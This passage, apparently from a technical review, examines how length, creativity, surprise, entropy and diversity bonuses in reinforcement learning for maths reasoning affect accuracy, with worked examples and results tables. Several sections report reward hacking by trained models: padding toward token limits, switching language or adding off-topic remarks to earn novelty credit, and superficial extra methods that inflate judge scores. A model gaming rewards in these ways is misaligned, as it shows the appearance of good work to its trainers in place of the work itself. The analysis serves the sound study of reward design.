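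When the researchers lowered the discount factor for correctness to 0.99 in the same experiments, the model used "alternatively" more often but scored only 47.9% on MATH-500, lower than before reinforcement learning. A discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the final reward to about 0.00004 of its value for a token 1,000 places earlier. The early steps of a good solution therefore got almost no credit, and the model dropped promising approaches too soon. "Alternatively" had become rarer when the model was padding its answers, so neither a rise nor a fall in the word's use is reliable evidence of better reasoning.

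### Paying for a moderate length

In May 2025, Xin and colleagues reported that models could learn from length and format with no answer key at all. They trained with GRPO and compared each model with an outcome-only run. A response earned 1 for format if it put a valid mathematical expression in a box, whether or not the expression was right. The length reward depended on x, the response's share of the 3,072-token limit:

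- up to half the limit: 1 − (1 − 2x)²
- beyond half the limit: 1 − 2(2x − 1)²

The length bonus started at 0, rose to 1 at 1,536 tokens, and dropped to −1 at the limit. A response could earn a positive total only if its format was valid, so one that ran past the limit without giving an answer could not.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another school competition.

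| Model | Before training | Outcome-only run | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

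Rewarding format and length together worked better than rewarding correctness on three models and worse on the other three. Much of the gain came from format. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward alone produced about 91% of the improvement that the correctness reward did, most of it in the first 15 steps. The researchers argue that the models could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to finish with a clear answer. In support, they found that pass@64 hardly differed between the untrained 7-billion-parameter model and the trained versions.

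Random rewards can also improve this Qwen model on older benchmarks, so the newer tests matter more. On three test sets that the researchers considered free of contamination, including AIME 2025, the model averaged 5.2% before training, 16.3% after training on correctness, and 18.8% after training on format and length. On one of the three sets, however, the model scored higher after training on correctness (15.0%) than after training on format and length (10.0%).

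Adding the length reward to the format reward raised the average for all six models, by 0.1 to 5.3 points. That is decent evidence that a moderate length target can help a model trained without a correctness reward. But the length reward's 3.8-point lead over the correctness reward on the 7-billion-parameter model may be noise. The researchers also tried a version of the length reward made of straight lines, with the same peak and the same values at both ends, and it averaged 51.0%, below even the format-only run. They conclude that the exact shape doesn't matter much, yet the two nearly identical versions gave results 5.8 points apart, which is more than the lead over correctness.

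This study doesn't contradict the failures of the plain length bonus, because it replaced the correctness reward instead of adding a bonus to it. It therefore can't show what happens when the two compete. Its reward also made responses only slightly longer. They shortened for the first 30 steps, as the model dropped redundant text, and then grew by an average of 14%. Measured repetition fell early in training and stayed low, despite examples like the one about the dogs.

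Placing the peak at 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the limit made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score stayed between 55.4% and 57.4%, and was highest at 80%. With the peak at 10%, responses kept shrinking, and accuracy rose briefly before it declined. With the peak at the limit itself, the reward never fell as responses grew. Responses quickly approached the limit, and the software began to cut them off, as it had under the linear length bonus.

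## What a creativity bonus measures

Psychologists usually call an idea creative only if it is both new and useful. In mathematics, the verifier tests much of an idea's usefulness, because a method that gives wrong answers is rarely useful as it stands. A creativity bonus that ignores correctness therefore scores only what its designer counts as novelty.

Adding the bonus to a correctness reward doesn't restore the psychologists' definition, which requires both originality and usefulness, because either one alone increases the sum. Under the formula Ye and colleagues used, a wrong answer with a creativity score of 1 still receives a reward of 0.2. This serves their aim of encouraging exploration in failed attempts only if the measure scores promising failures higher than merely strange ones.

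### Five responses to one problem

Suppose a model has to add up the first 100 odd numbers, 1 + 3 + … + 199. The answer is 10,000. The model writes eight responses, four of which give the standard solution in slightly different words, so there are five kinds of response:

- **Standard and correct.** It uses the formula for an arithmetic series, 100 × (1 + 199) / 2.
- **Unusual and correct.** It describes a square made of dots, in which each odd number adds an L-shaped border, so 100 borders make a square with sides of 100. It contains no formulas.
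- **Ingenious and wrong.** It writes each odd number as the difference between two neighbouring squares, so that almost everything cancels, but it goes one step too far and answers 101² = 10,201.
- **Gibberish.** It consists of random words and made-up formulas, with no answer.
- **Long.** It works through five methods, from the series formula to subtracting the even numbers from the sum of 1 to 200, and answers 10,000.

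### A language model's rating

Ye and colleagues headed their judging prompt as a creativity score, but in it they give GPT-4o the role of a "Thinking-Effort Grading Assistant". GPT-4o reads the problem and one response, and considers how many strategies the response tries, how deeply it explores them, how creative and novel its ideas are, and how persistently and rigorously it tests them. It then chooses a score, using these bands as a guide.

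| Score | What the response shows |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no effort, in an extremely short response that explores no strategies |
| 0.2–0.4 | Minimal exploration, perhaps a single strategy or very little reasoning |
| 0.5–0.7 | At least a couple of approaches, or some detail |
| 0.8–0.9 | Several strategies, with iteration and some creativity |
| 1 | Extensive exploration, with varied methods and a lot of detail |

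The standard solution should score between 0.2 and 0.4. The dot argument may score somewhat higher for its unusual idea, but it also tries only one strategy. The ingenious wrong answer should score about the same as the dot argument, because GPT-4o has to ignore correctness. Gibberish should score close to 0, and the long response 0.8 or more.

GPT-4o scores each response without access to the others, so it can rate only whether an idea seems unusual in general. If all eight responses used the dot argument, all eight could receive credit for novelty.

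### Surprise

Software can use the probabilities of a response's tokens to calculate how unexpected the whole response was. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, used the average surprise per token as a bonus:

B = −(1/T) × (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_T)

T is the number of tokens, and p_t is the probability that the current model gave to token t. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has 4.6. Without dividing by T, the sum would act as a length bonus, because surprise is never negative and each extra token would add to it.

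The group had first tried to count how often the model produced similar chains of thought. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers intended to represent its meaning, and sorted the embeddings into cells. Most responses fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

Surprise needs no such comparison, but it takes no account of whether the text makes sense. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a surprise of about 11.5 if the model considers all of them equally likely, and more on average if it doesn't. Gibberish therefore scores far above any proof. Dai and colleagues warn that a model could earn the bonus with surprising text of low quality, so they limit it relative to the correctness reward r:

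total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, a × B)

Here ω is a weight that usually falls during training, *a* scales the surprise, and κ sets the cap. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 has a cap of 0, so it earns no bonus. A wrong answer with a reward of −1 can earn some of the bonus, so a confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one.

For PPO, Dai and colleagues also derive a bonus from the value model. They give the model several output heads, train each on a different sample of the data, and use the standard deviation of the heads' predictions as the bonus. The heads disagreed more on problems unlike the training data. This supports treating disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity, but unfamiliar text can still be worthless.

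#### Surprise under an earlier model

A new method stops being surprising under the model as the model learns it, so a bonus based on the current model keeps changing what it rewards. To avoid this, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) measures surprise under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

Maniparambil and colleagues also replaced the average surprise of all tokens with the average surprise of the 100 most surprising ones. The model's responses ran to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so the plain average barely varied between responses to the same problem. Suppose two 25,000-token responses differ only in 100 tokens, each with a surprise of 5 in one response and 1 in the other, and no other token has a surprise above 1. The plain averages differ by 100 × 4 / 25,000 = 0.016, while the top-100 averages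 differ by 4. In their data, they found that the change made differences between responses to the same problem 10 to 15 times larger.

The top-100 average favours longer responses, a drawback they don't discuss. The 100 most surprising tokens are the top 2% of a 5,000-token response but the top 0.4% of a 25,000-token one. If token surprise followed an exponential distribution with the same mean in both, the top-100 average would be about 4.9 times that mean in the shorter response and 6.5 times in the longer one. The longer response would score a third higher even if it contained no new ideas. But repeating a passage word for word would add little, because the model can easily predict the second copy.

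### Token entropy

Entropy measures how undecided the model is before it draws the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one token a probability of 1, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. It equals the average surprisal (negative log probability) of a next token sampled from the model's distribution at that position.

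Entropy and surprise differ in which response gets the credit. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. The entropy is 0.33 whichever token the model samples, but the surprise is 0.11 for the common token and 2.3 for the rare one. As Dai and colleagues point out, an entropy bonus at that position therefore gives nothing extra to the response that took the less likely path. It also rewards uncertainty whether the choice is between two wordings of the same step or between two methods.

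### Difference from other responses

A designer can also compare each response with the others to the same problem. Hu and colleagues defined two measures for DIVER, the method whose invariance theorem failed at the last token, that make this comparison.

Their textual difference uses BLEU, a score that researchers developed for machine translation. BLEU looks at how many of the short word sequences in one text also occur in another, and lowers the result if the first text is shorter. For response i in a group of G responses,

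textual difference = (1/(G − 1)) × Σ (1 − BLEU(i, j))

where the sum runs over every other response j. Length alone can make this score high. A response four times as long as another can match at most about a quarter of its own word sequences, so the two differ by at least about 0.75. If the response is a quarter as long as the other, the penalty for shortness multiplies BLEU by e^(1−4), or about 0.05, so the difference is at least 0.95. The formula therefore favours any unusual length, short or long. In training, the drift was towards long responses, which grew rapidly when Hu and colleagues let wrong answers earn the bonus.

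The other measure is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response in the group:

equation difference = (formulas found only in this response) / (all formulas in this response)

A program finds formulas by searching for their typesetting marks. In a check on five responses, it found 87 of 95 formulas. It compares them as strings of characters, so "x = 2" and "2 = x" would count as different. A response with no formulas scores 0, so the dot argument gets no credit for its originality. A model could also raise its score by adding irrelevant formulas. A response with one unique formula out of four scores 0.25, and adding 12 such formulas, all unique, raises the score to 13/16, or 0.81.

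Hu and colleagues tested whether these measures capture differences in meaning by comparing them with two measures of similarity based on models' internal representations. All the measures ranked four trained models in the same order. This is weak support, because ranking four models doesn't show that a measure picks out the right response within a group. Dai and colleagues' failed attempt at counting also suggests that embeddings can miss differences in reasoning.

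*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the correctness reward by a related measure, the share of a response's four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. The model often exploited this measure by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty. After answering one geometry problem, it described what it had learned, suggested similar problems and predicted how hard it would rate the question. These remarks counted as novel because other responses were unlikely to contain them.

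### Difference in meaning or strategy

*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 to illustrate the problem with measuring creativity by wording. One response applies the quadratic formula and writes out √(25 − 24). Another uses the same formula but goes straight to (5 ± 1)/2. A third factorises to get (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. The first two share a strategy, but a measure based on wording may treat all three as different.

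#### Meaning clusters

For their main method, called Darling, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether two responses are equivalent. A response's diversity score is the share of the other responses that are not equivalent to it. (The paper's formula, read literally, counts the equivalent ones, but its worked example shows that it should count the others.) In the group of eight, each standard solution differs from four of the other seven responses, so it scores 4/7, or 0.57. The other four responses each score 1, provided the classifier treats the long response as different from the standard solution.

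Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, produced the labels used to train the maths classifier. Its task was to judge whether two responses used different strategies. Its instructions were to answer yes if the responses used different methods or concepts, or if they shared a general approach but differed in crucial intermediate steps. Under the second criterion, the standard solution with a mistake in a crucial step could count as a new strategy.

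The classifier agreed with Llama on 89% of 200 test examples. If its errors were independent, it would get all seven comparisons for a response right only 44% of the time. Each error changes the score by 0.14.

#### Rarity of the strategy

*Rewarding the Rare* uses a language model to sort all the responses to a problem into groups by strategy. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the one in training, such as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for a 7-billion-parameter one. Its prompt is stricter than Darling's, because it tells the judge to separate responses only if their overall strategies are completely distinct. Each response then gets a weight

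w = 1 / f^α

where f is the number of responses that share its strategy. The setting α, which is unrelated to the α in Ye and colleagues' formula, runs from 0, which ignores rarity, to 1. With α = 1, each of the four standard solutions gets a weight of 0.25, and a response with a strategy of its own gets 1.

The weight multiplies the GRPO advantage. A wrong answer usually has a negative advantage, so a rare strategy that fails gets a larger penalty than a common one that fails. Ye and colleagues' bonus instead rewards exploration in failed attempts.

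The judge has to put every response into exactly one group, even though the long response uses five strategies and gibberish uses none.

### Which measures reward which responses

The table compares the scores of the five kinds of response before any adjustment for correctness. Scores given as numbers follow from the make-up of the group, assuming the classifier and the judge treat the long response as a separate strategy. Scores given in words are estimates based on how each measure works.

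| Measure | Standard, correct | Unusual, correct | Ingenious, wrong | Gibberish | Long, five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's rating | Low | Medium | Medium | Lowest | Highest |
| Surprise, current model | Low | Medium | Medium | Highest | Low |
| Surprise, frozen model | Low | Medium | Medium | Highest | Medium |
| Token entropy | Low | Medium | Medium | Highest | Medium |
| Textual difference | Low | High | High | High | High |
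| Equation difference | Low | 0 | High | High | Medium |
| Meaning cluster | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy rarity (α = 1) | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the measures scores the unusual correct answer above the ingenious wrong one. Equation difference even scores the wrong answer higher, because that answer contains formulas and the dot argument doesn't.

Only GPT-4o's rating ranks gibberish below the standard solution. This suits Ye and colleagues' aim of rewarding promising failures, since a judge that assesses effort can distinguish an attempt from gibberish. Most designers of the other measures give the bonus only for correct answers or otherwise tie it to the correctness reward, partly because their measures can't make that distinction.

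Milder nonsense, such as the off-topic remarks that Li and colleagues found, is a greater practical danger than pure gibberish. A trained model seldom writes gibberish, so training has little of it to reinforce, but a fluent model can easily write the milder kind.

### How much of a judged creativity score is length

GPT-4o's rating is also the only measure in the table that ranks the long response clearly first. Three of its four criteria take space to satisfy: trying several strategies, explaining them in detail, and testing and refining them. The fourth, a novel idea, could fit into two lines. The lowest band describes a response as "extremely short", and the prompt has no instruction to disregard length or mark down irrelevant text.

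Other designers have penalized padding. Hu and colleagues had a judge model compare finished solutions from DIVER and other methods on criteria that included relevance and efficiency. They used the judge only for evaluation, but the same criteria could be used in a training reward.

With Ye and colleagues' weights, the two bonuses are also similar in size. Using several strategies instead of one might raise the creativity score from 0.3 to 0.9, which adds as much reward as a gain of 15 percentage points in accuracy. Under the length bonus, going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens adds as much as a gain of 18.75 points.

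Ye and colleagues blurred the distinction when they described the experiment that compared training with and without the length bonus. They called the length term a "creativity reward proportional to length". The term isn't proportional to length, and the wording may be left over from an earlier draft.

#### Evidence that model judges favour length

Li and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, give some idea of how length affects GPT-4o's judgements. For each of 805 prompts, GPT-4o chose between the trained model's response and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the win rate and the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for differences in length, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent. "Quality" is the score from a separate reward model.

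| Training reward | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.6 | 31.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality only | 57.0 | 48.7 | 8.3 |
| Quality × four-word novelty | 66.5 | 53.8 | 12.6 |
| Quality × meaning clusters | 65.3 | 55.2 | 10.2 |

Before training, the adjustment made almost no difference. After training on quality alone, it removed about 31% of the apparent improvement. It also changed which diversity measure ranked first, although differences of little more than a point could be noise.

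This evidence about the creativity rubric is indirect, because GPT-4o was choosing between answers to everyday requests, not rating the effort in a maths solution. The adjustment may also remove some real benefits of longer answers. But the judge was the same, and it had not been told to reward thoroughness. A rubric that asks for detail and several strategies would probably strengthen its preference for longer answers.

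GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge of novelty. Li and colleagues tested how well different models matched human opinions on whether two responses were equivalent. On 100 held-out prompts, GPT-4o did worse than two small classifiers trained for the task, which were right 78% and 79% of the time.

One advantage of a judged creativity bonus over a length bonus is that GPT-4o can detect repetition. The easiest way to raise the score is therefore to add another method, or something that looks like one. On the sum of odd numbers, a model that has already found the answer, 10,000, could raise its score from about 0.3 to at least 0.8 by solving the problem four more ways. The extra methods might catch a mistake, but the score would rise just as much if they were all superficial.

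Before training starts, a designer can measure how length affects the bonus. The simplest test is to pad a set of solutions with restatements that add no ideas, then have the judge rate the original and padded versions. If the padded versions score higher, the bonus rewards length. A second test is to add a superficial extra method to each solution, which shows whether the judge can distinguish real exploration from the appearance of it.

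## What happened to correctness when novelty was rewarded

Only a training run can show whether rewarding a judge's scores leads to fewer correct answers, even if a padding test has already shown that the judge favours long responses. Few such runs have rewarded a judge's creativity scores. Most of the evidence comes from bonuses that software computes from probabilities or from counts of answers, and correctness rose in some of those experiments and fell in others.

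### A bonus from a creativity judge

When Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o's creativity rating as the bonus, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 rose from 70.2% to 73.4%, a gain of 16 problems out of 500. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, so chance could easily produce a gain of this size. Comparing the two sets of answers problem by problem would give a more precise estimate.

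The run shows that a creativity rating with a weight of 0.2 doesn't necessarily ruin accuracy. It can't show that the rating helped, because Ye and colleagues reported no accuracy for an outcome-only run. If such a run had reached 75%, the bonus would have lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and if it had reached only 71%, the bonus would have raised accuracy by 2.4. A small loss, like the one in Punjwani and Goldblum's experiments, is a realistic possibility. Even a gain over an outcome-only run might come from longer responses rather than more inventive ones.

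There is much less direct evidence that a judged creativity bonus lowers accuracy than there is for a length bonus. Several groups saw models write up to the token limit when length was rewarded. But nobody seems to have made even the basic comparison between a model trained with a creativity judge and one rewarded only for outcomes, so the evidence against creativity bonuses comes mainly from arithmetic and from results with other novelty measures.

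OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a playful style had the side effect of spreading mentions of goblins through its models' answers. The case shows how a rewarded style can spread, but it isn't evidence that accuracy fell, because an answer that mentions goblins can still be correct.

### When an entropy bonus helped and when it hurt

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* compared GRPO with and without an entropy bonus on four tasks. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, the model works out from people's statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. In Countdown, it combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. The table shows pass@8 in per cent.

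| Task | Estimated solutions per problem | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | 1.5 | 47.1 | 38.1 | −9.0 |
| Maths | 3.7 | 78.6 | 72.6 | −6.0 |
| Countdown, three numbers only | 6.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 | +1.0 |
| Countdown | 15.7 | 73.4 | 76.8 | +3.4 |

The bonus cost six points in maths even on pass@8, which ought to favour variety.

The paper's explanation is that variety helps on problems with many correct solutions. When a problem has only one or two, most of the extra variety comes from new incorrect solutions, so the bonus reduces correctness.

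The paper's mathematics shows where the loss comes from. Suppose training has a KL penalty of strength β and a bonus equal to γ times the surprise of the whole response under the starting model. The best policy then gives each response y a probability proportional to

π_base(y)^(1 − γ/β) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here π_base(y) is the probability of response y before training, and r(y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 if not. The second factor favours correct responses. The exponent on the first factor flattens the distribution, which makes rare responses more likely relative to common ones, whether or not they are correct.

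For example, let e^(1/β) be 20 and let γ be half of β. One problem has a single correct response, which the starting model gives 50% of the time, and 50 wrong ones at 1% each. Training raises accuracy to 95% without the bonus but only to 74% with it, because the flattening raises the relative weight of all 50 rare mistakes. Another problem has 50 correct responses and 50 wrong ones, each at 1%. Accuracy there reaches 95% with or without the bonus, since the flattening affects both groups equally.

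The four results fit this account, but they are a small test of it. If the number of solutions had no influence, the four changes would still fall in the predicted order one time in 24. The tasks also differed in model size and training length, with 7 billion parameters and 100 steps for knights-and-knaves and 3 billion and 320 steps for Countdown. On three-number Countdown, plain GRPO left only 2.3 points to gain. The bonus removed about 43% of the remaining failures there and about 13% on the full game, so the order of these two tasks reverses when gains are measured as a share of remaining failures.

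The solution counts are also rough. GPT-5 estimated them from 200 problems per task, and it was prompted for the number of different approaches to each problem rather than the number of correct answers. In one Countdown problem, the goal is to make 93 from 5, 94, 9 and 44. Both 94 + 44 − 5 × 9 and 94 − (5 × 9 − 44) work, but one is a rearrangement of the other, so they could reasonably be counted as one solution or two.

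The size of the bonus doesn't fully explain the loss in maths. The table used a coefficient of 0.05, the largest the researchers tried. But the bonus also did worse than plain GRPO on MATH-500 in a separate comparison, which used whichever of four coefficients gave the best pass@64.

Experiments that treated correct and wrong responses differently better support the explanation that variety among wrong answers lowers accuracy. The researchers rewarded surprise in correct responses and penalised it in wrong ones. On maths benchmarks, this raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over plain GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. The penalty alone also raised scores at every number of attempts.

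#### A collapse that was not a Goodhart distortion

The same researchers tested an existing reward that scores a correct answer lower when the model was already likely to write it. With a coefficient of 0.05, the model trained normally on Countdown. At 0.15 and above, training collapsed and accuracy dropped to 0.

This collapse in accuracy doesn't meet the definition of a Goodhart distortion, because the model didn't find a way to score well without solving problems. The rarity term only scaled the ordinary reward, which was 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one. A model with no correct answers therefore earned at most 0.1 per response, so the composite reward must have collapsed too. The paper doesn't establish why training became unstable.

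### A theory of the trade-off

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, derive a similar cost of entropy from a general model of training. They assume that:

- the number of possible responses to a problem is finite, which a token limit guarantees;
- training can set the probability of each response separately;
- every response keeps some probability above zero;
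- the reward is bounded, with 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one in their main analysis;
- training moves smoothly in whichever direction most improves the objective.

The objective is the expected reward plus a diversity term, minus a KL penalty. Part of the diversity term is the entropy of the whole distribution of responses, with a weight ε. Under these assumptions, training always settles on the same distribution wherever it starts. With entropy alone, and no KL penalty, each wrong response ends up e^(−1/ε) times as likely as each correct one. If there are M correct responses and N wrong ones, accuracy is

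M / (M + N × e^(−1/ε))

Accuracy depends heavily on how many wrong responses there are for each correct one. If there are a million, accuracy is 99.8% when ε is 0.05, 62% when it is 0.07 and 2% when it is 0.1. A bonus weight that seems safe can therefore be close to one that ruins accuracy. The formula also fits the Countdown results, because a problem with more correct responses loses less accuracy at the same ε. A KL penalty would reduce the effect by discouraging text that the starting model almost never writes.

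Entropy over whole responses can also act as a hidden length bonus. There are far more possible long responses than short ones, so evening out their probabilities moves most of the probability to long text. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar make this point about Direct Preference Optimization, a different training method that, in their model, evens out the probabilities of correct responses.

Entropy also rewards mere rewording, so they add a penalty when correct responses resemble each other. The penalty doesn't apply to wrong responses, so it narrows the gap in reward between right and wrong ones. If the penalty on a correct response is s, each wrong response is e^(−(1 − s)/ε) times as likely as that correct one. With ε at 0.1 and s at 0.5, a wrong response is about 150 times as likely, relative to a correct one, as it would be without the penalty. If s is above 1, wrong responses become more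 likely than correct ones. Applying a diversity term only to correct answers therefore doesn't protect accuracy if it lowers their reward too far.

The only experiments are simulations with 12 possible responses, eight of them correct and spread across three strategies. All three strategies survived with entropy alone, so the simulations don't show that the extra penalty is needed to keep them. They also can't show the main drawback of entropy, because only four of the responses are wrong. With rewards of 1 for correct responses and 0.2 for wrong ones, and the largest entropy weight simulated, 0.1, the formula gives a total probability of about 0.02% for wrong answers.

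The least realistic assumption is that each response's probability can change separately. In a real model, an update on one problem also affects responses to other problems.

### Exploring during training and varying answers afterwards

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that as outcome-only training concentrated a model on the correct answers to problems it had solved, the model also tried fewer different answers on problems it hadn't solved. Eventually, the model had solved fewer of the training problems over the course of training than the untrained model did with the same number of samples. This is a strong argument for some kind of exploration bonus, because training on correctness alone can make the unsolved problems harder to solve.

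The bonus rewards rare final answers. If the model has given an answer N times for a problem during training, the answer earns 1/√N, multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the model. Counting final answers is practical because the models gave fewer than 50 different ones per problem on average, even after many samples. The update applies only to the reasoning tokens, not the final answer, to keep the model from earning the bonus by attaching an odd answer to ordinary reasoning.

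They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Qwen2.5-7B base model on an easier set of problems from MATH and a harder set from DAPO. The table shows pass@1 followed by pass@32 at the end of training, as percentages averaged over several maths benchmarks and three random seeds.

| Run | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
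| Rare-answer bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| Rare-answer bonus minus a constant | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Penalty for repeated answers | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The plain bonus helped the Llama model and slightly hurt the Qwen model. Qwen's losses at the end of training are within the variation between seeds, but at the best checkpoints the bonus lowered its pass@1 by 0.6 points for both training sets, at least twice the standard deviation across seeds. The extra exploration helped the models solve more of the training problems but slightly lowered Qwen's accuracy on new ones, which resembles the weaker form of a Goodhart distortion.

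Song and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from revisiting wrong answers. The verifier always grades the same answer the same way, so repeating a wrong one reveals nothing new. But an answer tried N times still earns a bonus proportional to 1/√N, which never reaches zero. After 100 failures, it is still a tenth of the full bonus.

Subtracting a constant fixes this. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive amount the first three times and is penalised from the fifth. On the easier problems the constant was 1, so the term could only discourage familiar answers. The researchers also switched the term off whenever every answer in a group was correct, because it would have penalised the model for repeating the right answer. This version had a higher pass@1 than the outcome-only run in all four settings.

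Subtracting the constant helped Llama partly because pass@1 declined less late in training. Between the best and last checkpoints, Llama's outcome-only pass@1 fell by 1.6 points on the MATH problems and 2.2 on the DAPO ones. With the constant subtracted, pass@1 fell by 1.4 and 0.1 points.

#### Why the two kinds of variety differ

A bonus for answers that are rare across all of training encourages a model to keep trying new ones, but it doesn't require variety at any one moment. The model could give the same rare answer in all eight attempts at a problem, then switch to another rare answer next time. It would explore well over the course of training, but a user who sampled eight answers would get the same one every time.

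A penalty for repeating an answer within a group of eight can fail to lead the model to the right answer. The model can avoid the penalty by giving the same eight different wrong answers every time it attempts the problem.

The results show a mild version of this difference. On problems it hadn't solved, Qwen averaged 5.4 different answers in eight attempts with the penalty for repeats, 4.9 with the rare-answer bonus minus a constant, and 4.8 in the outcome-only run. On solved problems, all three averaged about 2.3. The rare-answer version solved more problems during training and usually ended with a higher pass@1, but the penalty for repeats gave a higher pass@32 in every setting.

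The choice between rewarding rare answers and penalizing repeats therefore depends on how people will use the model. For Qwen trained on MATH, rewarding rare answers gave slightly better accuracy on a single attempt (39.1% against 38.2%), but penalizing repeats is better for someone who can sample 32 answers and check them (61.0% against 57.8%). Neither loses much accuracy compared with outcome-only training, so trading accuracy for variety mostly means choosing between two useful bonuses.

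### Training on puzzles and testing on maths

A novelty bonus can also help a model more on new kinds of problem than on the kinds it was trained on. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on maths. They first trained it on another model's correct puzzle solutions. From that starting point, they used reinforcement learning both with and without a bonus for correct responses that were unlikely under the starting model. The bonus could change the reward by at most 0.2. The table shows pass@1 and then pass@32, in per cent.

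| Run | OlymMATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlymMATH-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.7 / 23.0 | 27.0 / 73.1 | 14.2 / 72.0 |
| Without the bonus | 2.8 / 29.0 | 29.6 / 75.4 | 15.9 / 73.0 |
| With the bonus | 3.2 / 36.0 | 28.5 / 76.7 | 15.4 / 71.0 |

The seven-point gain in pass@32 on the hardest benchmark is the main result. A user who samples one answer would hardly notice it, because pass@1 rose by only 0.4 points on that benchmark and fell by 1.1 and 0.5 points on the other two benchmarks.

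The gain is also less certain than it looks. Of the 100 hard problems, 16 were solved only by the model with the bonus and 9 only by the model without it. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 23% of the time. The researchers also reported the checkpoint at which the bonus run did best on maths, which tends to make the gain look larger.

Their explanation is that ordinary reinforcement learning suppresses habits that help a model recover from a bad start. A classifier labelled each passage of reasoning by its purpose. On the hard problems, the average number of passages proposing a tentative idea fell from 2.0 per response to 0.6 without the bonus, but only to 1.2 with it. The average for passages abandoning an approach fell from 0.41 to 0.08 without the bonus and stayed at 0.41 with it.

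These habits can directly account for only a small part of the gain. On the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, it succeeded in 24 of 512 attempts. Only three of those 24 successes contained the recovery patterns the researchers were looking for, though the patterns were about eight times as common in successes as in failures.

The bonus more clearly reduced accuracy on new puzzles of the kinds used in training. At the checkpoint used for maths, accuracy on Bridges, a puzzle about connecting islands, was 79.5% without the bonus and 46.0% with it. On Undead, it was 57.0% without the bonus and 47.0% with it. The bonus model did better on the other two puzzles, by 13.2 points on Pattern and 2.5 on Galaxies. At each run's best checkpoint for puzzles, average accuracy was 63.8% without the bonus and 58.4% with it, up from about 32% before reinforcement learning.

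That is the pattern of the weaker distortion, but the logged bonus would not show it. The bonus compares each correct response with the other correct responses to the same problem, so its average stays close to zero however unusual the responses become. Trainers who use this kind of bonus should also log the raw surprise score.

Before the full runs, the researchers tried several ways of encouraging variety in smaller pilots, with two kinds of puzzle and a limit of 12,000 tokens instead of 28,000. Two versions that added token entropy to the advantage had best pass@32 scores of 17.0% and 14.0% on the hard maths problems, below the 23.0% that the model scored before reinforcement learning. An ordinary entropy bonus reached 28.0%, the same as the novelty bonus at that scale, but peaked at step 5 and then declined.

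The researchers describe the two weak versions as falling below the baseline, but that baseline of 29.0% comes from a full-scale run. No small-scale run without a bonus is available, so the smaller training set and shorter limit may explain some of the gap. The small-scale novelty bonus is a fairer comparison, and the two versions scored 11 and 14 points below it.

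## Paying the bonus only for correct answers

Maniparambil and colleagues paid their novelty bonus only for correct responses, and their model still did worse on new puzzles than the one trained without it. Restricting the bonus in this way is a common remedy, but it doesn't always work. Designers have four main remedies, and often combine them:

- A gate pays the bonus only when the answer is correct.
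- A product multiplies the correctness reward by the bonus instead of adding the two.
- A cap limits the size of the bonus.
- Decay reduces the weight of the bonus as training goes on.

### The remedies applied to one group

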